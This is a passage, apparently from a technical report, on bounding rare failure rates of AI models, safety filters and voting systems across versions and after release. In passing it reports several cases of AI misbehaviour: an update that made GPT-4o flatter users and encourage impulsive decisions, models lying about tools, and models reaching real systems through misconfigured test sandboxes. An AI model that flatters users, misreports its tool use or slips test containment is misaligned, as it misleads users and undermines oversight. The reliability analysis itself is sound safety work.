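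Chen compared this with a prediction based on how often each pair of models is wrong together. The prediction assumes that each model has a hidden, normally distributed score on each problem and is wrong if the score is too low. The correlations between scores are chosen to match the pairwise results as closely as possible. The predicted all-wrong rate was 2.3%, less than half the true rate. A cruder calculation, which used the ordinary correlation between models' right-or-wrong results, was too low by a factor of 32, but Chen attributes most of that gap to using the wrong kind of correlation.

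Better correlations can't solve the problem, because Chen proves that with three or more models, pairwise results don't determine the all-wrong rate. Suppose three safeguards each miss 100 of 10,000 harmful outputs, and every pair has 10 misses in common. Both columns of this table fit those figures:

| Outputs missed by | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one safeguard | 240 | 270 |
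| Exactly two | 30 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 10 |

The miss rates and pairwise correlations are the same in both columns, but ten harmful outputs get past all three safeguards in one column and none do in the other. Pairwise results do give an upper limit on this number, since all three safeguards can't miss more outputs together than any two of them do.

A common-shock model explains why the gap grows with the number of models. Suppose every model fails on a fraction π of queries, and on the rest each fails independently with probability a. The all-wrong rate for m models is

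π + (1 − π)a^m.

As m grows, this falls towards π, while the prediction from hidden normal scores falls towards zero. In Chen's data, a simplified version of that prediction, which used the same correlation for every pair of models, was accurate for two models but too low by a factor of 2.5 for all 67.

All 67 models got only a few of the same problems wrong, and errors in the benchmark could explain some of these. A wrong answer key, or a grader that rejects a valid way of writing the answer, would also make every model appear wrong. Chen graded 18 models on 63 programming problems by running their code, and all 18 failed the same 5 problems. This makes benchmark errors less likely to be the whole explanation.

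Multiple-choice benchmarks can also hide a weakness that all the models share, because with four options and dozens of models, at least one is likely to guess correctly. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice science questions, each question was answered correctly by at least one of them. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 such questions, every model in that test got the same ten wrong.

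Almost all these measurements concern wrong answers to questions, not catastrophic acts. Models get a hard mathematics problem wrong because they lack the ability to solve it, whereas a model that helps with a serious crime has the ability to help and its training to refuse fails. Safeguards against such help could fail together more often than these figures suggest if one jailbreak works on all of them, or less often if their developers train them on different kinds of attack. The experiments are good evidence against assuming independence, but they don't provide a beta factor for severe harms.

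### Voting among three models

Tunctürk and colleagues used the beta factor in estimating the reliability of a working system. The system lists the official hazard statements for a substance from European Chemicals Agency web pages. Three models read each page, and a program called the voter keeps every statement that at least two of them report. On substances with several statements, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash failed in 7 of 69, and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed in 30 of 70.

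If the voter itself fails with probability V and at least two models fail together with probability J, the whole system fails with probability

V + (1 − V)J.

However many models the developer adds, this can't fall below V. The researchers combined the test results with a range of priors and got these estimates:

| System | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini alone | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Vote, beta factor 0, perfect voter | 3.5% to 6.1% |
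| Vote, beta factor 100%, perfect voter | 3.5% to 7.1% |
| Vote, beta factor 0, voter fails 5% of the time | 8.3% to 10.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash alone | 8.2% to 12.6% |

Voting protects against choosing a poor model, but it isn't clearly better than the best model alone, because the two weaker models can outvote it. If the voter failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini.

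The beta factor has little effect here, partly because the calculation multiplies it by the failure rate of the best model. That model hardly ever fails, so even a beta factor of 100% adds few joint failures. The vote is most at risk from errors that the two weaker models share and the best one avoids, but the calculation assumes that the weaker models make those errors independently.

The tests provide little evidence about such errors. If the two weaker models failed independently, they would be expected to fail together in about three runs, and they never did. But Gemini failed on only one of the seven substances and Qwen on three, so their failures had a 4 in 7 chance of not overlapping even if they were unrelated. The voted system failed once in 90 runs, when a server error removed Gemini's answer and one of the two remaining models left out a hazard statement. The fault was in how the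 voter handled a missing answer, which the reliability model doesn't cover.

### Testing a filter on the model's own failures

To predict how many failures will reach users, a developer needs the filter's miss rate on this particular model's failures in use. In the example population, a tester who knows the hazardous family can try 100 of its prompts and run the filter on the 20 or so failures they produce. If the filter misses 10, the 95% interval for its miss rate is 27% to 73%, which corresponds to between 5 and 15 failures a day. This estimate is rough, but it rules out a rate of 0.2 failures a day.

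A tester who hasn't found the family has no failures to test the filter on. The bound for the model and filter together is therefore still 0.03%, the bound for the model alone from 10,000 clean independent prompts. The test doesn't justify multiplying that bound by the filter's 1% miss rate to get 3 in a million, because the filter might miss every failure that the test didn't find. Establishing 3 in a million directly would take about a million prompts through the whole system with no failure getting past the filter.

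The tester can count part of the filter's protection by measuring its miss rate on each family in its test set and using the highest rate. If that is 50%, the bound falls to 0.015%, provided the filter does no worse on any family outside the test set. The grader should also be as different from the filter as possible. If both are the same model, the grader will probably miss the same failures as the filter, and the test will record none getting through even if many do.

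Average miss rates can also lead a developer to choose the wrong filter. Suppose an alternative misses 5% of harmful outputs in every family. Its miss rate on the varied test set would be five times that of the filter that misses 1%, but in the example population it would let through one failure a day instead of ten.

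## When the model changes: evidence across versions and after release

The calculations so far assume that the model stays the same, but developers keep changing it. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year of its launch. After each update, it is unclear how much the evidence from earlier versions applies to the new one.

### One fault in every copy

Everyone who uses a version is using the same weights, so a fault from training is present in every conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Offline tests and a small trial with users also looked good. The rollout took two days. OpenAI recognised the problem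 that weekend and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Faults can also enter after training, through the software and hardware that run the model. In August and September 2025, three such bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour. It also reports that a misconfiguration corrupted the output of three models and that a compiler bug affected a fourth model for almost two weeks. The routing error lasted from August 5 to September 4, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

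Tests can also share a fault, so testing several versions doesn't give independent evidence about anything the tests have in common, such as the environment or the grader. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The same outside partner had built all the tests, even though they involved four different models.

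### A failure rate for each version

A *hierarchical model* describes this variation in two steps. Each version v has a failure rate, μ_v, drawn from a distribution that represents the developer's process of training and checking. That version then fails on each prompt with probability μ_v.

Suppose five versions each pass 10,000 independent prompts without a failure. If all five and the next version have the same failure rate, the tester can pool the results. The 95% upper bound on that rate is then 3/50,000, or 6 in 100,000.

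Now suppose that each version has a probability π of carrying a severe fault, one that 10,000 prompts would almost certainly expose. All five versions are free of it with probability (1 − π)⁵. Setting this to 0.05 gives

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%.

Testing each version on a million prompts wouldn't lower this figure, because there would still be only five versions. Bounding π at 5% takes 59 clean versions. The calculation also treats the versions as independent draws, but developers often build each version from the previous one. If all five share a base model and the fault comes from it, they count as one draw and the bound rises to 95%.

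The bound is even weaker if the tests could easily miss the fault. If the faulty versions fail on 1 query in 10,000, each has a 37% chance of passing all 10,000 prompts, and the bound on π rises to 71%. If they fail at the example population's rate of 2 in 100,000, five clean versions don't bound π.

Between these extremes, failure rates may vary smoothly from version to version. The beta-binomial model used for prompt families applies here too, with versions in place of families:

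| Correlation between results from one version | 95% bound on the average failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 in 100,000 |
| 0.0001 | 9 in 100,000 |
| 0.001 | 25 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 131 in 100,000 |

A correlation of 0.001 gives a design effect of only 1.05 in a family of fifty prompts, but 11 with 10,000 prompts per version. Such a correlation is plausible, since it arises if one version in fifty fails on 1 query in 1,000 and the others never fail. The beta-binomial bound is too low for that pattern, as it was when a few prompt families were very bad. If up to 45% of versions could carry the fault, the average failure rate could be as high as 45 in 100,000.

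Five clean tests contain no information about how much failure rates differ between versions. Results for common failures suggest that the differences are large. In OpenAI's deployment data, for example, the rate of lying about tools more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Direct tests of the new version remain valid however much versions vary, because they require no assumption about its predecessors. Ten thousand clean prompts, meaning prompts that produce no failure, bound its failure rate at 3 in 10,000. Clean prompts can also greatly reduce a high initial probability of a fault. If an assessor initially assigns a 45% probability to the new version failing on 1 query in 1,000, a thousand clean prompts reduce it to 23%, and 10,000 reduce it to about 1 in 27,000. But if the suspected fault causes failures at the example population's rate, 10,000 clean prompts reduce the probability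 only from 45% to 40%.

### Replacing a version with a better one

Developers usually believe that a new version is at least as safe as the old one, and regulators sometimes accept this argument. French railway law requires that a change leave safety "at least equivalent", and American rules allow simplified approval of a medical device if it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) calculates how much such a belief supports confidence in the new version. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which takes the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs.

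Let c be the assessor's confidence that the new system fails no more often than the old one, whose failure rate p is known. If the new system is no worse, its rate is at most p. If it is worse, nothing in the assessor's beliefs stops it from failing every time. The expected failure rate is therefore at most

cp + (1 − c) = 1 − c(1 − p).

With p at 1 in 1,000 and c at 90%, this is about 10%. Even with c at 100%, it is 1 in 1,000, the same as for the old system.

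Tests without a failure quickly lower the new system's worst-case expected failure rate at first. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's rate is at most 1 in 1,000 and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. A thousand failure-free tests lower the new system's worst-case expected rate from 11% to 1.04 in 1,000. Further tests barely reduce it, and it can never fall below 1 in 1,000 because the assessor has expressed no belief that either system is better than that. If the assessor also gives a 50% probability to the old system never failing, 10,000 failure-free tests can lower the rate to 3.7 in 100,000, but that extra belief is hard to justify for a language model.

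#### Why the old version's record is an optimistic prior

Littlewood and colleagues show that using the old version's failure-rate distribution as the prior for the new version is optimistic once testing begins, even if the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse.

Suppose the old version's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 1 in 1,000. After the new version passes 10,000 prompts, an assessor who reuses this prior all but rules out 1 in 1,000 and expects a rate of about 1 in a million. But if the old version's rate was 1 in 1,000, the new version could be better and still fail on 1 query in 10,000, which would give it a 37% chance of passing the test. Assuming the new version's rate is 1 in 10,000 in that case, the expected rate after the test is about 2.8 in 100,000, some 27 times higher. A new version that is no worse than the old one can have an intermediate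 failure rate that the old version's distribution doesn't include and the test can't rule out.

The effect is smaller with a smooth prior. In one of the paper's examples, 100,000 tests without a failure support an expected rate of 2.6 in 100,000, about three times the rate the reused prior would give.

#### How confident a developer can be

The argument depends on c, and there is little reason to think c is close to 100% for rare failures of language models. The GPT-4o update passed its tests, and users in the trial liked it. Even OpenAI's deployment simulation, a much better test, was wrong about the direction of change about a quarter of the time for failures common enough to measure.

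A new model's greater ability can also create new kinds of failure. A model that can't write a working cyberattack has no failures of that kind, however willing it is to help. A more able successor could refuse 99% of such requests and still be more dangerous. The developer therefore has to justify c separately for each kind of severe harm. An average over many safety benchmarks isn't enough, because improvements on common failures can hide a new rare one.

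The same mathematics applies when the system stays the same but its surroundings change, with c as the confidence that the new use is no more demanding than the old. Littlewood and colleagues cite the Ariane 5 rocket, which reused a guidance unit from Ariane 4 on the mistaken belief that the new flight conditions would be no harder. People can start using a chatbot in new ways without any decision by the developer. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which hadn't been a primary focus of its safety work.

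### Confidence from safe operation

A long period of use without accidents is evidence that a system will stay safe for a while longer. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how much longer. They start from the assessor's probability P that the system's failure rate is zero, and use a fleet of self-driving vehicles as their example.

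Suppose the system has worked without failure for some amount of use and the assessor wants to know about the next k times as much. Let x be the probability that a faulty system would have survived the past use. The probability that the coming use is also free of failures is

[P + (1 − P)x^(1 + k)] / [P + (1 − P)x].

The assessor doesn't know x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest probability. A very unreliable system would already have failed, and a very reliable one probably won't fail soon, so the worst case lies in between. With P = 90% and k = 5, the worst case is x ≈ 0.69, which gives a probability of 94%.

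To be 95% confident that the model will go without failure for as much future use as it has already had, the assessor needs a P of 82%. P must be 92% for five times as much use and 95% for a hundred times as much, so for long forecasts the past use adds almost nothing to what the assessor already believed.

The forecast covers a fixed amount of use, so it runs out sooner as use grows. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, a forecast covering five times the past use (k = 5) lasts only about 1.45 times as long as the fleet has already operated. Chatbot traffic can grow much more abruptly. Suppose a developer sends 1% of a million daily queries to a new version, and it handles the first day's 10,000 without a failure. With k = 5, the forecast covers the next 50,000 queries, which would take five days at 1% of traffic or 72 minutes at full traffic.

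#### When the starting belief is wrong

In the example population, the result depends heavily on P. The new version has an 82% chance of getting through its first 10,000 queries without a failure. If it does, an assessor with a P of 92% would be 95% confident of no failures in the next 50,000, though the real chance of at least one is 63%. The calculation is still correct, because the assessor allowed an 8% chance that the model was faulty, and this one is. But an assessor who couldn't justify a P of 92% gains little from the formula.

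Strigini (2025) gives an example in workshop slides on safety claims. If an assessor is 90% sure that the probability of an accident per mission is 1 in 10 million, and thinks it is otherwise 1 in 100, the average probability is about 1 in 1,000. Nearly all of that average comes from the 10% chance of the higher rate. Missions without an accident lower the average by making the higher rate less likely. After 1,000 such missions, the average is at most about 4 in 100,000, even if the higher rate could be anything up to 1 in 100.

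Bishop and colleagues show that, for short forecasts, the starting belief can be about a very small failure rate instead of one of exactly zero. If the model is expected to fail once in 100 million queries, the next 50,000 queries add a risk of only 0.05%. Over a year at a million queries a day, the same model would fail between three and four times on average, so its failure rate could no longer be treated as zero.

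The method also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes, and a single failure destroys all the confidence gained so far. Bishop and colleagues think it suits vehicles that do a fixed job in a controlled place, such as a mine. For cars that are upgraded often, it would cover only the short periods between upgrades, unless the developer can show that each upgrade doesn't reduce safety. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) is about how to combine that argument with evidence from past operation. For a chatbot, combining them would require justifying both P and c. Bishop and colleagues also warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the failure rate fluctuate without any lasting improvement.

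### Counting failures after release

Deployment soon provides far more data than any test. A million queries without a failure would give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the failure rate, a hundred times lower than the bound from a failure-free test of 10,000 queries. But the operator may not notice every failure, so the bound must be divided by the share that monitoring and user reports catch, as with an imperfect grader. If that share is 1%, a day of a million queries with no observed failures gives a bound of 3 in 10,000, the same as the test. The example population would produce 20 failures that day, and the operator would have an 82% chance of seeing none of them.

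Failures also arrive in bursts. Suppose a trick spreads online and causes 200 failures over three days, and the operator sees no others in a month of 30 million queries. The observed rate is 6.7 per million, with a 95% interval of 5.8 to 7.7 if the failures are treated as independent. But the operator has seen only one burst, which is compatible with an average of anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6 bursts a month. If every burst caused 200 failures, the interval would run from 0.17 to 37 per million. It would be wider if burst sizes varied.

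A month without failures has the same weakness as evidence. Counting queries gives an upper bound of 1 in 10 million on the failure rate, but counting days shows only that bursts of failures start less than about once every ten days.

Operators therefore need to count both failures and separate events. The number of failures measures the harm done, while the number of separate events indicates how often to expect another cause. Anthropic's four incidents comprised seven test runs, because four runs of one evaluation attacked the same target. All seven runs trace back to misconfigured environments from one partner, so they are closer to one observation than to seven when estimating how often new causes of this kind arise.

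The count also depends on which records are searched. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 records and found three of the incidents. It missed a set of records from tests with internet access, which contained the fourth. A later scan of about 481 million records found no others as severe. Dividing four by 481 million wouldn't give a useful failure rate, because few of those records came from tests in which such an incident was possible.

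#### What to record

To group failures by cause, the operator needs detailed logs. Salako and Muhammad suggest that operators of self-driving cars record the software version, inputs and driving conditions for every decision, and they show that coarser records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when an assessor uses them cautiously. For a language model, the equivalent would include the weights, system prompt, tools and server type. In Anthropic's routing error, about 30% of users of its coding tool, Claude Code, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server, and their later messages tended to go to the same server (Anthropic, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues*, 2025). Without a record of the server type, those failures would seem to cluster by user for no reason.

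### Releasing in stages

Developers can limit the harm from a shared fault by giving a new version to a small share of users first. OpenAI took about five days to complete its GPT-4o rollout, notice the problem and restore the old version. Over five days at a million queries a day, a version with the example population's failure rate would produce an average of 100 failures if it served all the traffic and one if it served 1%.

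Releasing a new version to 1% of traffic first reduces failures because fewer people use it while the operator is noticing a fault and withdrawing the version. If the operator always noticed the tenth failure and could withdraw the version immediately, users would suffer ten failures with either a staged or a full release, only more slowly at 1% of traffic. Staging therefore helps most when failures take days to discover.

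Small stages also provide less evidence. At 1% of traffic, the example population has a 37% chance of producing no failures in five days, and the developer would need 15 days without a failure to bound the rate at 2 in 100,000. If the developer picks whole companies or regions for the first stage, their queries may come from few prompt families, which would make the bound weaker than one from the same number of independent queries.

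A stage can also lack whatever triggers the fault. Willison (2025), a programmer, quotes Google Cloud's report on an outage that year. Google had introduced the faulty code region by region, but the part that failed ran only after a certain policy change, which none of the regions had during the rollout, so the rollout gave no warning. In the GPT-4o trial, by contrast, users probably did encounter the fault, but OpenAI was measuring whether they liked the answers and had no specific test for sycophancy.

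### When an update voids an earlier bound

A bound from testing applies to one system under one distribution of queries. New weights void it as a statistical guarantee, even if the developer has good reason to expect an improvement. Changes that leave the weights alone can also void it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* reports that three product changes made Claude Code worse for some users in spring 2026, while the same models worked normally for customers who used them directly through Anthropic's API. The cause was hard to see because each change affected different users at different times, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes. A bound measured through the API wouldn't have applied to Claude Code.

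Some updates allow a developer to carry the old bound over. If the old and new systems answer the same query using the same random numbers, one can fail where the other doesn't only if their outputs differ. So

μ_new ≤ μ_old + P(outputs differ).

If the old and new versions give identical outputs on 10,000 prompts, the probability of a difference is at most 3 in 10,000. Adding this to an old bound of 3 in 10,000 gives 6 in 10,000, which is worse than grading the new outputs directly. But comparing outputs needs no grader, so the developer can do it millions of times. Three million identical pairs would add only one in a million to the old bound. This could work for a server software change meant to leave answers exactly the same, but not for new training, which changes the wording of most answers, or for hardware whose rounding differences do the same.

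An added filter that can only block outputs is the easiest case. It can't create a harmful output, so the old bound still holds for the same queries. The developer has to check that the filter does nothing else, such as rewriting answers, and that users don't reword blocked requests and try again. If users do, the traffic has changed and the old bound no longer applies.
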